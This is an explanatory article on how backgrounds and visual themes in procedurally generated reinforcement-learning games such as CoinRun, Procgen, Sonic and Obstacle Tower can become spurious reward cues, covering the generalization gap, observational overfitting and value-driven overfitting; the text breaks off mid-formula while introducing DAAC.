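# Backgrounds, Colours and Visual Themes as Misleading Reward Cues in Procedurally Generated Training Environments

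## What does a level generator decide, and which parts of the picture are irrelevant to the task?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Researchers often train agents on video games and show them only the picture on the screen. That picture contains things that matter to the game, such as walls and enemies, and scenery that doesn't. The agent has only the rewards to help it tell them apart, and in a limited set of training levels the scenery can happen to correlate with reward. For example, most of the levels with a blue sky might be easy. An agent that picks up on this pattern has learned something that doesn't hold for the game in general.

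Much of the research on this problem uses software that automatically generates levels and selects their scenery. This software can supply separate sets of levels for training and testing, which hand-made games rarely can.

### Learning to act from images

These games run in steps. At each step the agent receives an observation (here an image), picks an action (here a combination of buttons) and receives a reward, which is a single number and usually zero. The agent picks actions according to its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a in situation s.

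The agent tries to maximise the return, which is all the reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, write it as

R_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. For CoinRun, a game that comes up constantly in this research, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, set γ to 0.999, because an optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. At that setting a coin 50 steps away is worth about 95% of its face value and a coin 500 steps away about 61%.

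The game renders each image from a state, which consists of the positions and velocities of everything in the game. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formal version, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. If the agent sees only an observation, a further function turns the state into that observation. Scenery enters through this observation function, and the transition and reward functions never use it.

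Most agents also learn a value function, which estimates the expected return from the current situation. Both the policy and the value function need an encoder, the part of the neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers (a feature vector) for the rest of the network to use.

The usual training algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). It plays a batch of steps with the current policy and compares the rewards that followed each action with the value function's prediction. Actions that turned out better than predicted become more likely, and those that turned out worse become less likely. PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. With the settings common in this field, shifting an action's probability in the favoured direction by more than about 20% of its old value does not improve the training objective any further.

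### One CoinRun level

Procedural generation means software builds content from rules and random numbers, so no designer has to draw each level. CoinRun, built by Cobbe and colleagues, generates its levels this way. Each level starts from an integer called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same level. The generator first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, each equally likely. The difficulty influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear.

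The player's character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. The character dies if it touches an obstacle. The level ends when the character dies, when it gets the coin, or after 1,000 steps. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin.

The same seed also fixes the level's visual theme. In the original CoinRun, Lee and colleagues count 34 backgrounds, 6 grounds, 5 looks for the player's character and 9 moving obstacles, and the generator picks among them at random for each level. Backgrounds, grounds and characters alone allow 34 × 6 × 5 = 1,020 combinations, none of which changes how far the character can jump or how deadly a saw is.

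It isn't always obvious from the screen which parts of the picture matter. A single frame of CoinRun does not show how fast the character is moving, which an agent needs to know to play optimally. So in the original version Cobbe and colleagues painted two small squares in the upper left corner whose colours encode horizontal and vertical speed. The huge landscape behind the character is irrelevant to the task, but someone new to the game would probably think it was important and take the squares for decoration.

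### Procgen and its switches

CoinRun became the first of the 16 games in the Procgen Benchmark, which OpenAI released in December 2019. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) describes the suite. Every game produces colour images of 64 by 64 pixels and accepts the same 15 actions. In one game a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, in another a small fish eats smaller fish, and several are platform games like CoinRun. The generator selects backgrounds and other artwork in all 16 games, from a larger pool in some than in others.

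The games have a hard mode, in which the agent trains on 500 levels for 200 million steps, and an easy mode, in which it trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps. When Kirk and colleagues call 200 levels the standard, they are giving the easy-mode figure. After training, the researchers stop all learning and measure the agent's average score on levels drawn from the full distribution the generator can produce.

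Agents score much lower when the number of training levels is limited. Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, report on a Procgen competition with two tracks, one with unlimited training levels and one with 200. Both tracks allowed 8 million training steps. They scaled scores so that 0 is roughly what an agent achieves without seeing the screen and 1 is roughly the maximum. The organisers' PPO baseline scored 0.37 with unlimited levels and 0.20 with 200.

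To find the zero point for CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy with its observations masked out. It averaged 5 points in a game where the coin is worth 10, so it got the coin about half the time. A 50% success rate in this version of CoinRun is therefore no evidence that an agent used the picture.

The official documentation, PyPI's *Procgen Benchmark* (PyPI is the public index of Python packages), lists four switches for the artwork:

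- `use_backgrounds` is on by default. Turning it off makes every background pure black.
- `restrict_themes` limits a game that has several themes to a single one.
- `use_monochrome_assets` replaces the drawn objects with rectangles of one colour each. The documentation recommends combining it with `restrict_themes`.
- `use_generated_assets` replaces the human-designed artwork with randomly generated artwork.

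Two more options, `start_level` and `num_levels`, set the range of seeds and so determine the training set. The original package now gets only bug fixes and minor updates, and it doesn't support Python versions after 3.10. Two newer versions, EnvPool and PyPI's *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments (Gymnasium port)*, keep the same options.

These tools can remove variety from the scenery, but none of them lets a user choose which background goes with which level. Tan, Wang and Wang (2023), in *C-Procgen*, complain that a level's number fixes both its layout and its landscape, but users can't tell from the number what either will be. Their modified version lets users change more than 200 settings, in categories such as game mechanics, rewards and map complexity, but they don't list artwork as a category. A researcher who wants to show an agent the same CoinRun layout with two different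 backgrounds will probably have to edit the source code.

The other main testing ground is the DeepMind Control Suite, which Tassa, Doron and colleagues introduced in *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018). An agent moves a simulated body, such as a walker or a pole on a cart, in episodes of 1,000 steps, and in nearly every task it earns between 0 and 1 per step. The tasks share one set of colours and textures, so the visuals vary only when researchers add variety, as they have in several "distracting" versions. *V-Simba* (2026) still treats the suite as a standard benchmark.

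### Nuisance features and spurious correlations

A generator might paint the sky of each level black or blue with equal probability, regardless of anything else in the level. Swapping one colour for the other at any moment in the game would not change the next state or reward that follows a button press, or which action is best. A part of the observation that can be changed without affecting any of these is a nuisance feature.

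Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, put the idea in a formula. They write the observation as

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

where s is the state and θ is the parameter that identifies the level. The function f produces the features whose meaning stays the same in every level, such as the character, monsters and items. The function g_θ produces the features that change from level to level and carry nothing of general use, such as backgrounds and textures. The function h combines the two into one image. Observational overfitting is their name for what happens when an agent overfits to properties of the observation that are irrelevant to the underlying dynamics.

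Colour can matter to the task. In Heist, a Procgen game about stealing a gem, each lock opens only with the key of its own colour. In Plunder, a marker in the corner of the screen shows the colour of the ships to sink, and the agent loses time if it hits the wrong ones. An agent that learned to ignore colour would do badly at both. In CoinRun, the appearance of some objects is only partly irrelevant. The agent needs to recognise a moving obstacle as an obstacle, but it doesn't matter which of the nine pictures the obstacle has. Backgrounds are the clearest example of an irrelevant feature, which is probably why so many experiments use them.

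A feature can predict reward without affecting it. Suppose the training set contains ten levels, five with a black sky and five with a blue one, and the blue ones happen to have more saws. The agent currently gets the coin in all five black levels but in only two of the blue ones. Sky colour is then reward-predictive, meaning that it is statistically associated with reward or return in the training levels. It is still a nuisance feature, because changing a blue sky to black would not remove any saws.

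The association in this example is also a spurious correlation, meaning one that disappears or changes in the wider population of levels. Across all the levels the generator can produce, black levels and blue levels have the same average number of saws. Other associations persist in new levels. For example, CoinRun's difficulty setting influences both the length of a level and the number of obstacles, so the two are as closely related in new levels as in old ones, and an agent can safely rely on that relationship. If a generator always gave hard levels a blue sky, sky colour would be a reliable predictor too, although it would still be a nuisance feature. CoinRun chooses backgrounds at random, so anything a background predicts in a training set is a coincidence of that set.

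Backgrounds can easily correlate with reward by chance, because levels differ so much in how much reward an agent can earn. Jumper, a Procgen game in which a bunny looks for a carrot, provides an extreme example. According to PyPI, a bug ends about 7% of its levels after a single action, nearly always with no reward. Each such level in a training set lowers the average return for its background.

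### The generalization gap

The standard measure of overfitting is the generalization gap, which Song and colleagues define as the policy's average return over the training levels minus its average return over the full distribution. In the original CoinRun experiments, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with PPO and an image network called IMPALA-CNN, and measured how often the agents got the coin, averaging over five runs.

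| Training levels | Success on training levels (%) | Success on unseen levels (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.39 | 66.58 | 32.81 |
| 500 | 99.16 | 80.25 | 18.91 |
| 2,000 | 97.82 | 90.92 | 6.90 |
| 4,000 | 97.70 | 95.87 | 1.83 |
| 16,000 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 0.27 |

In other Procgen games, closing the generalization gap takes more than the 100 levels that look sufficient from the second column alone. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019) reports that agents need 500 to 1,000 levels before they generalize, and in some cases as many as 10,000 to close the gap.

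A small gap between training and test performance does not always mean that an agent generalises well. Kirk and colleagues point out that a model performing at chance in both training and testing has a gap of zero, and they recommend reporting the gap alongside test performance, never in its place. Cobbe and colleagues found Procgen games in which the gap was small only because the agent did badly in both training and testing.

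The gap has a more serious limitation for studying backgrounds, because a new seed changes the layout and the scenery together. An agent trained on 500 levels may fail in a new one because the background misled it or because it never learned to clear the chasm in that level, and the 18.91 points in the table don't show which.

The gap is also very weak evidence of how the agent handles unfamiliar scenery, because the training and test levels use the same pool of artwork. If the generator picks each of the 34 backgrounds with equal probability, the chance that a given background is missing from 500 training levels is (33/34)^500, or about one in three million. The agent has therefore already seen practically every background in the test.

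Scenery can make an agent fail in two ways, and the standard protocol can expose only the first, in which the agent has learned a false association with a familiar colour. In the black-and-blue example, an agent might play too cautiously in every new blue level because blue coincided with failure in training. The second kind of failure comes from unfamiliar scenery. Even if sky colour predicted nothing in the training levels, an agent might fail when it first sees a green sky, because its encoder turns green pixels into feature values that the policy did not encounter in training. To find this second kind of failure, experimenters have to hold some backgrounds out of training, as Lee and colleagues did when they trained agents on a single CoinRun level and then changed only its background.

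## How can a background chosen at random come to predict reward?

Scenery can come to predict reward in three ways. CoinRun picks a level's background without regard to its saws and chasms, but a small set of levels still contains coincidences. For example, the desert levels may happen to be short. Scenery can also slide across the screen as the character advances, so that the position of a cloud shows how far the character has got. And some generators give each world or each range of difficulty its own look instead of choosing scenery at random.

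A background that is identical in every frame of every level can't predict reward, because it looks the same whether the agent is about to succeed or fail. Procgen's pure black backgrounds meet this condition. A single landscape may not, because if it scrolls as the character runs, its position changes with the character's progress. Song and colleagues write scenery as g_θ(s), where θ identifies the level and s is the state of the game. Scenery can match reward by coincidence only if it varies with θ. Scrolling scenery varies with s, and a constant background varies with neither. An agent trained against a constant background may still fail when it first meets a different one, but not because it learned a false association between background and reward.

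### Coincidence in a small set of levels

The following figures, which are calculated from simple probability rather than measured in experiments, show how large the coincidences are likely to be. They assume that each level's background is chosen independently of everything else in the level, and that every background is equally likely. Independence is a reasonable assumption for Procgen. According to the documentation of the US Army Research Lab's *Procgen OOD Benchmark*, an extension that can withhold chosen backgrounds from training, the background, characters, enemies and platform difficulty are sampled independently for each level.

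Suppose there are n training levels and K backgrounds, and someone tries to guess the agent's return in each level from its background alone. The best guess is the average return over the training levels with that background. These averages differ by luck, so the guesses account for some of the variation in return even though the background has no effect on it. On average the share they account for is

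(K − 1) / (n − 1)

because the K averages have K − 1 ways to differ from one another, out of the n − 1 ways in which the levels differ. With CoinRun's 34 backgrounds and 200 levels this is 33/199, or 17%. With 10,000 levels it is 0.3%. The 17% is worth nothing on new levels. Guesses based on the background would do worse there than the plain average over all levels, with a squared error about a fifth larger.

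With 200 levels, each of the 34 backgrounds appears in about six. Suppose an agent gets the coin in 80% of levels whatever the background. If every background appeared in exactly six levels, the agent would, by chance, succeed in all six for about nine backgrounds and fail in at least half for about three. An agent that learned to play cautiously in front of those three would be learning from noise. With 10,000 levels, each background appears in nearly 300, and the agent's success rate would be within five points of 80% for almost all of them.

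In a particular training set, background can predict reward much better than it does on average. In the earlier example of five black levels and five blue ones, where all three failures happened under a blue sky, sky colour accounts for 43% of the variation in success, compared with an average of 11% for two colours and ten levels. If you scattered three failures at random over those ten levels, all three would land on the same colour one time in six.

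A background can still predict reward after the agent has mastered its training levels, even though an agent that gets the coin 99% of the time leaves few failures to predict. The levels differ in length, and discounting makes a distant coin worth less than a near one, so by chance some backgrounds will go with higher returns than others. The value function has to predict these differences, so value estimation is a likely way for the network to come to encode the background.

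### When the appearance identifies the level

CoinRun has 1,020 combinations of background, ground and character, even without counting the pictures for obstacles. If each level in a training set of 200 draws its combination at random, an average of about 82% of the levels, or (1019/1020)^199, will have a combination that no other level in the set shares.

By the same reasoning, the full combination accounts for about 91% of the variation in return among 200 levels. It effectively identifies the level, so an agent that can recognise it could learn a separate policy for each level. With 10,000 levels, almost no combination belongs to a single level, and the figure drops to about 10%.

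*DRED* (Garcin, Doran et al., 2024) gives a small example of this problem. An agent in a grid sees only the squares next to it and is supposed to follow blue tiles to a goal. One training level has a recognisable first view and a shortcut that isn't marked in blue. The agent can learn to take the shortcut whenever it sees that view, and ignore the tiles. If a new level starts with the same view but has its goal somewhere else, the agent is likely to take the old shortcut.

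They also tested whether real agents' features identify the level. They trained standard PPO agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game, then trained a linear classifier to name the current level from the feature vector that the policy and value function share. It was right 49% of the time, when guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. They connect this to the generalization gap through a bound:

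gap ≤ √( (2D² / |L|) · I(L; π) )

Here |L| is the number of training levels and D depends on how large returns can be. I(L; π) is the mutual information between level and policy, which measures how much the agent's action probabilities reveal about which level it is in. This information can't exceed the logarithm of |L|, so the bound shrinks as levels are added. Across games and ways of choosing training levels, the gap had a correlation of 0.6 with how much information the agents' features contained about the level.

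This is good evidence that agents' features encode which level they are in, but much weaker evidence about backgrounds, because a classifier can also recognise a level by its walls. Removing the information doesn't necessarily help either. When Garcin and colleagues trained mostly on levels that were hard to identify, the classifier's accuracy fell to 19% and the gap shrank more than under any other strategy they tried, but the final test scores were the lowest of any strategy.

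### Scenery that scrolls with progress

Coincidences between levels need several levels. Scrolling scenery can predict reward within a single one.

The standard example is Sonic the Hedgehog, a series of platform games in which the player mostly runs to the right. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) turned 58 levels from three of the games into a benchmark. The agent earns reward in proportion to its horizontal distance from the start, scaled so that reaching the end of any level gives 9,000 points, and it can earn a bonus of up to 1,000 for speed. Anything on the screen that changes steadily as the character moves right is therefore correlated with reward.

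Song and colleagues trained agents on 47 Sonic levels until they scored about 5,000, and tested them on 11 others. They made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted clouds and background textures, as well as the score display and timer in the corner. Song and colleagues attribute this to the background moving backward as the character moves forward, which correlates it with progress.

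An agent could learn two things from this movement. One is that the character is running right when the clouds slide left, which is true and useful in every level. The other is that when a certain cloud reaches the middle of the screen, there is a pit ahead and it should jump. That works only in the level where the agent learned it. The saliency maps show that the network's output is sensitive to pixels that have no effect on the game, but they don't distinguish between these two lessons or show how many points an agent would lose without the clouds.

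An agent could probably earn quite a lot just by knowing how far along it is, judging by a baseline from the Sonic benchmark called JERK, which doesn't use the screen. JERK tries simple sequences of buttons and replays the ones that earned most. Averaged over all the episodes in a million steps of practice on each test level, it scored 1,904 points, even with random delays in the controls. PPO, a standard learning algorithm that uses the screen, scored 1,489 over the same period when it learned each level from scratch. People averaged 7,438. An agent that also used the scenery to find its place in a memorised routine should be able to do better than JERK.

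The agent's own habits can strengthen correlations between background and reward. Suau (2025) describes this problem, called policy confounding, in *Breaking Habits*. A policy influences both what the agent has observed and what it will observe next, which can create correlations between observations and reward that don't hold outside the agent's usual trajectories. For example, clouds might drift at a steady speed whatever the character does. If the agent always runs at the same pace, it always reaches the pit under the same cloud, but if something delays it by a second, the cloud will have moved.

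Several earlier tests of changing backgrounds used scenery with little or no relation to progress. An agent that fails when a random video plays behind it may only be confused by the video. Song and colleagues stress that their test requires the background to be related to progress, which makes it a test of learning from a false cue.

### Themes tied to a world or a difficulty

Game designers often give each world its own look, and a generator can do the same. In Sonic, each zone has a unique set of textures and objects, which its acts (the individual levels) mostly share. Some zones also have their own mechanics, such as levers that throw the player into the air, so a zone's textures can predict well what the player will have to do. The Sonic benchmark preserves this relationship because its test set takes single acts from zones with more than one act, so most of the textures and objects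 in the test levels also appear in training.

Obstacle Tower, a 3D game built for AI research (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, *Obstacle Tower*, 2019), ties its look to difficulty. The agent climbs a tower of up to 100 floors, whose layouts grow more complex towards the top. The game has five visual themes, including Ancient, Moorish and Industrial, and under the standard settings every tenth floor adds another theme (Pleines, Jitsev and colleagues, *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations*, 2020). The first ten floors are always Ancient, and from floor 10 the generator chooses randomly between Ancient and Moorish. A Moorish room therefore means that the agent has reached at least floor 10, where a difficult block-pushing puzzle also first appears.

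More training levels would not weaken this association, because every tower from the standard generator has it. The generalization gap can't be used to detect an agent that relies on it, because new towers also have Moorish rooms on the higher floors. This reliance would hurt the agent only if someone changed the generator, for example by putting Moorish rooms on floor 1.

Pleines and colleagues did remove the link between theme and height, though for a different purpose. They limited the tower to its first ten floors and alternated three themes at random during training. On new towers with those three themes, agents reached about floor 6 on average, but with two themes they had never seen, they reached about floor 1. Since the themes had no built-in relation to difficulty, this drop is mainly evidence of failure with unfamiliar scenery. Themes in Obstacle Tower also change the geometry of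 objects, so part of the drop may come from doors and keys with new shapes.

The same experiment shows how a theme can come to predict reward even when the generator doesn't link the two. One puzzle requires two precise jumps to reach a key. After training on all three themes, agents solved it 33% of the time in Modern, 30% in Industrial and never in Ancient. If an agent is worse at seeing or moving in one theme, that theme predicts lower reward for as long as the weakness lasts.

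Researchers can also link backgrounds to reward by fixing the order of levels. In one Procgen experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence, in which finishing one level led to the next and any failure ended the episode. Each level's appearance therefore indicated how many levels the agent had already cleared. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but tests on random sequences of levels showed that they had learned almost nothing of general use. Few agents had ever got past the 20th level, so the lack of variety in the layouts would probably have caused this even if the backgrounds had played no part.

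### Why training can leave the scenery in the policy

An agent may come to rely on a background that predicts reward, but it does not have to. If it sees both a cloud and a pit, it could learn to respond to the pit alone and do just as well in training. Song and colleagues showed why this may not happen, using a problem simple enough to analyse exactly.

The problem is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a textbook exercise in control. The state is a list of numbers, each new state is a linear function of the old state and the action, and the agent pays a cost that grows with the square of both. Song and colleagues gave the agent an observation with two parts:

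o = [ W_c·s ; W_θ·s ]

The matrix W_c is the same in every level and represents the character and monsters. The matrix W_θ is random, seeded by the level number, and represents the scenery. Both parts contain the complete state, so this is an extreme version of the scrolling cloud. By default, the useful part had 100 numbers and the scenery had 1,000.

The policy is a matrix K that turns the observation into an action, a = K·o. If P is the matrix that gives the best action from the state itself, then in a single level every policy of the following form is optimal, whatever the value of α:

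K = [ α·P·W_cᵀ , (1 − α)·P·W_θᵀ ]

The agent uses only the useful part when α = 1, only the scenery when α = 0, and half of each when α = 0.5. All three policies perform exactly equally well in training. A new level has a different W_θ, so the scenery part produces meaningless output and only the policy with α = 1 still works.

Song and colleagues worked out which of these gradient descent finds in a one-step version of the problem. Gradient descent is the standard method of training a network, adjusting its weights a little at a time to reduce its error. If the weights start at zero and there is one training level, α = 0.5, because both parts predict the right action equally well and so get equal weight. With m training levels, the useful part gets a weight of m/(m + 1) and each level's scenery gets 1/(m + 1), so with ten levels the useful part has a weight of 10/11. However many training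 levels there are, the agent is perfect on them, so there is no error left to reduce and the weight on the scenery remains.

Starting from random weights, as is usual in practice, makes the problem worse. Gradient descent changes the weights only in directions present in the training observations. The policy's random weights in other directions stay the same, and some of them will affect the agent's actions when new scenery appears.

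In experiments on the full multi-step problem, Song and colleagues found that the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of scenery dimensions, so four times as many dimensions meant about twice the gap. Their theorem for the one-step problem does not predict this growth, and they suspect that the more complicated shape of the multi-step cost causes it.

The structure of the policy also affected the gap. Replacing the single matrix K with a product of several matrices reduced it, even though a product of matrices is itself a matrix and so doesn't let the policy compute anything new. The gap apparently shrank because gradient descent then ended up with smaller overall weights.

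Scenery is harder to filter out in a game than in the LQR problem. In the LQR problem it always occupies the same inputs, so a penalty on the policy's first-layer weights can largely remove its influence. A pixel in Sonic may show a cloud at one moment and an enemy at the next, so the policy cannot ignore the scenery by switching off a fixed set of inputs.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about how to describe the problem. Song and colleagues treat each level as its own decision process, drawn from a distribution. Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, think this is unnecessary because the levels of a game share one set of rules. In their view, the levels are parts of one process, and the agent has seen too few of its states and images. This explanation fits coincidences, which more samples remove, better than it fits Obstacle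 Tower, where Moorish rooms would still be on high floors however many samples the agent saw.

### How much scenery can a network memorise?

Song and colleagues next tested how well an agent could do with the background alone. They passed the state of an LQR problem through a random image-generating network, different for each level, and showed the agent only the resulting image. No single policy can decode the images of every possible level, so an agent that succeeds must have memorised how each of its training levels turns states into images.

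They compared three networks that researchers use for CoinRun. NatureCNN, a small design from early work on Atari games, could memorise 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA could memorise 2 but not 5, and IMPALA-LARGE, a deeper version, couldn't memorise even 2. Surprisingly, the larger networks memorised fewer levels, though NatureCNN has about 600,000 parameters, IMPALA 622,000 and IMPALA-LARGE 823,000. The networks that memorised fewer levels also generalise better, with IMPALA-LARGE doing best on new CoinRun levels and NatureCNN worst.

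Song and colleagues attribute this to implicit regularisation, where a network's structure steers training towards simpler solutions even when nothing in the training objective favours them. They think the residual blocks in the IMPALA networks, which add a layer's input back to its output, may be responsible. This is plausible, but the networks also differ in other ways.

The limits of 30 levels and 2 levels apply to abstract images of an abstract control problem and shouldn't be read as limits for games. The IMPALA-CNN agents trained on 100 CoinRun levels mastered nearly all of them, but much of what they learned didn't carry over to new levels. The choice of network also makes a large difference in CoinRun. When Song and colleagues trained 16 image networks on 100 levels, all scored 9 or 10 out of 10 in training, but their test scores ranged from 2.5 to 6.5.

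### What more training levels change

If coincidences were the main problem, the gap should shrink as the training set grows, and in CoinRun it does. The table compares the gaps Cobbe and colleagues measured, in percentage points of levels solved, with the calculated size of the coincidences.

| Training levels | Variance the background explains by chance (%, calculated) | Levels with a look of their own (%, calculated) | Gap, Nature-CNN (points) | Gap, IMPALA-CNN (points) |
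|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.6 | 61 | 27.31 | 18.91 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 38 | 23.19 | 12.87 |
| 2,000 | 1.7 | 14 | 17.05 | 6.90 |
| 4,000 | 0.8 | 2 | 11.83 | 1.83 |
| 8,000 | 0.4 | under 0.1 | 4.92 | 0.84 |
| 16,000 | 0.2 | under 0.1 | 1.66 | 0.27 |

The curve doesn't show whether the background causes the gap, because every new seed changes the layout and the look at once. A larger training set contains more arrangements of platforms, chasms and saws. An agent can memorise that the third platform is followed by a saw just as it can memorise that deserts are easy, and more levels make both habits less useful.

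The two networks' drop in performance on new levels doesn't closely match the strength of the coincidences either. At 4,000 levels, the background explains less than 1% of the variance by chance, yet Nature-CNN agents still do about 12 points worse on new levels than on training levels. Coincidences involving the background alone are probably too weak to explain that. IMPALA-CNN agents, which are exposed to the same coincidences, have a gap of less than 2 points.

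RandomMazes, a second game from the same experiments, shows that layout can produce such a curve with hardly any scenery. Every cell is a wall, an empty space, the goal or the agent. After training on 16,000 mazes, Cobbe and colleagues' agents solved 99% of those mazes but only 87% of new ones, whereas the gap in CoinRun had almost disappeared with that many training levels. Closing the gap in RandomMazes took about 128,000 mazes. Its agents also needed memory, so the comparison isn't exact, but backgrounds clearly aren't necessary for a large gap.

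Training on more levels can also make agents better players in general. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant with many coins, the average score on the training levels rose from 10.4 with 1,600 levels to 15.2 with about 410,000. Cobbe and colleagues think a larger set provides a better range of easy and hard levels to learn from. Some of the improvement on new levels therefore comes from greater skill rather than from relying less on false cues.

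Keshari (2026) reports in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* that Heist agents trained for 25 million steps on 200 levels averaged 6.94 on those levels, while random button presses earned 3.54. On new levels, the agents scored no better than random, and longer training had not helped. They had learned something that worked only in the 200 training levels, but we can't tell from the scores whether they recognised the mazes or the artwork. The size of a gap also depends on how the agent picks its actions. In Miner, a Procgen game about digging for diamonds, the same agents averaged 5.93 on new levels when they sampled from their action probabilities and 0.60 when they always took the most probable action.

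A better experiment would keep the number of levels fixed and change the number of backgrounds. The US Army Research Lab's extension allows this in CoinRun. Withholding 17 of 34 backgrounds from a 200-level training set would cut the expected share of variance from 17% to 8%. The test levels would have to use only backgrounds from training. Otherwise, agents trained on fewer backgrounds would also face more unfamiliar ones in testing, and the results would again combine the two kinds of failure.

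## Why does estimating value draw background features into the policy?

An agent doesn't need the background to choose the right action, but it may need it to predict how much reward is still to come. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) call this the policy-value representation asymmetry, and argue in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that it is an important cause of overfitting. The right action can be the same in two levels with different values, so the value function needs features that identify the level. Most agents that learn from images use one encoder for both the value function and the policy, so the policy receives those features too.

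### Two Ninja levels with the same opening

Their example comes from Ninja, a Procgen platform game in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal somewhere to its right, and nothing otherwise. Two levels open with equivalent scenes. The character, bombs and platform are in the same places, but one level has a black background and the other a blue one. The best action in both is to move right. A PPO agent finishes the black level in 24 steps and the blue one in 50, so with the discount factor of 0.999 that Raileanu and Fergus use, the opening scenes have these values:

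black: 10 × 0.999^24 ≈ 9.76

blue: 10 × 0.999^50 ≈ 9.51

The visible layout doesn't account for the difference, because the rest of each level is off the screen. To predict both numbers correctly, the value function has to use something that differs between the two images, and the background is the obvious candidate. In a new level, a black background wouldn't help predict the distance to the goal.

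Failures probably create much larger differences in value than the quarter of a point in the example. The PPO agents in this study averaged 7.3 points on their Ninja training levels, so they failed about 27% of the time. A level that the agent always fails has a value of zero. The pressure to recognise individual levels is therefore likely to be stronger than in the example.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives an example without scenery. An agent on an assembly line accepts or rejects one part at a time. It only needs to know whether the current part is defective to act well, but to estimate value it needs to know how many parts are left, which varies from level to level. The most compact features for estimating value here don't contain enough information to choose the right action.

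### How the features reach the policy

With a shared encoder, PPO maximises a single combined objective:

J_PPO = J_π − α₁·L_V + α₂·S

J_π is higher when the policy favours actions that turned out better than predicted, L_V is the squared error of the value predictions, and S is a bonus for varied actions. The two α's are weights. Every update changes the encoder to improve the total. If telling black from blue reduces L_V, the encoder will tend to develop a feature for it. The policy takes the same feature vector as input, so its actions can come to depend on the colour even though using colour doesn't improve J_π.

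Training may never undo this, just as it left some weight on the scenery in Song and colleagues' linear problem.

Sharing an encoder does help, though, because L_V gives the encoder a learning signal at nearly every step, whereas the signal from J_π is noisy and often sparse. Without any value signal, an agent might never learn useful features.

### Evidence from PPO agents

To test the argument, Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 levels of each Procgen game. In most games, the agents with more training levels scored higher on new levels but predicted value less accurately. In a single environment, by contrast, agents that estimate value better usually play better. Raileanu and Fergus think accurate predictions were a sign that the agent had memorised details of its levels.

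This correlation is fairly weak evidence. A larger training set makes values harder to memorise and also improves test scores for reasons unrelated to the value function, such as the agent seeing more layouts. Value error and test score would then rise together even if neither affected the other.

They also followed the predictions of three agents through one Ninja level:

| Agent | Training levels | Test score | Value loss |
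|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 200 | 5.9 | 0.2 |
| PPO | 10,000 | 8.8 | 0.3 |
| DAAC | 200 | 7.3 | 0.2 |

DAAC, their own method, uses separate networks. It predicted value as accurately as the PPO agent trained on 200 levels but did better on new levels. DAAC's 7.3 slightly overstates its usual performance in Ninja, where it averaged 6.8 over ten runs and PPO averaged 5.9.

The value predicted by the PPO agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly from the start of the level to the goal, as the true value does, while the agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such linear trend. Raileanu and Fergus conclude that the agent trained on 200 levels could predict how many steps remained, which it could not have worked out from the visible layout alone. But it could have identified its place in the level from a distinctive arrangement of platforms as easily as from the background.

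In Ninja, Climber and Jumper, researchers compared value predictions for the first image of each of 200 levels that every agent had trained on. The predictions varied less from level to level when the agent had trained on more levels. Since the first image doesn't show how a level ends, widely varying predictions suggest that an agent recognises individual levels.

Only one of Raileanu and Fergus's experiments changed the background alone. For each of Ninja, Jumper and Climber, they took 1,000 images from 20 training levels, made ten copies of each image with different backgrounds, and measured how much each network's outputs changed. Among agents trained on 200 levels, DAAC's features and predictions changed less than PPO's, but the change in action probabilities did not differ significantly between methods. They consider this last result inconclusive because some buttons in these games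 do the same thing, so two policies can assign different probabilities to actions and still play identically.

DAAC's predictions would probably change less than PPO's even if DAAC were equally sensitive to the background, because here it predicts advantages, which are usually much smaller than the values PPO predicts. The features of different networks may also differ in scale. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that separate networks make the features less sensitive to the background, but it doesn't show that the agents act differently as a result.

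### Predicting the advantage instead

The obvious remedy is to give the policy and the value function a network each. But Cobbe and other researchers had tried this in 2020, and the agents made no visible progress on many games, even in training. Raileanu and Fergus blamed the loss of the value signal and looked for something else the policy network could learn to predict. They chose the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour:

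A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value of situation s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a there. Suppose the agent in the Ninja example stands still for one step and then plays as before. It reaches the goal one step later, so its return shrinks by a factor of 0.999. The advantage of standing still is then:

black: 9.76 × (0.999 − 1) ≈ −0.0098

blue: 9.51 × (0.999 − 1) ≈ −0.0095

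The values differ by 0.25, but the advantages differ by only about 0.00025. The background colour therefore barely helps a network predict advantages. A trained PPO agent also estimated very similar advantages for doing nothing in these two scenes.

DAAC, short for Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic, puts this into practice. Its policy network maximises

J_DAAC = J_π + α_s·S − α_a·L_A

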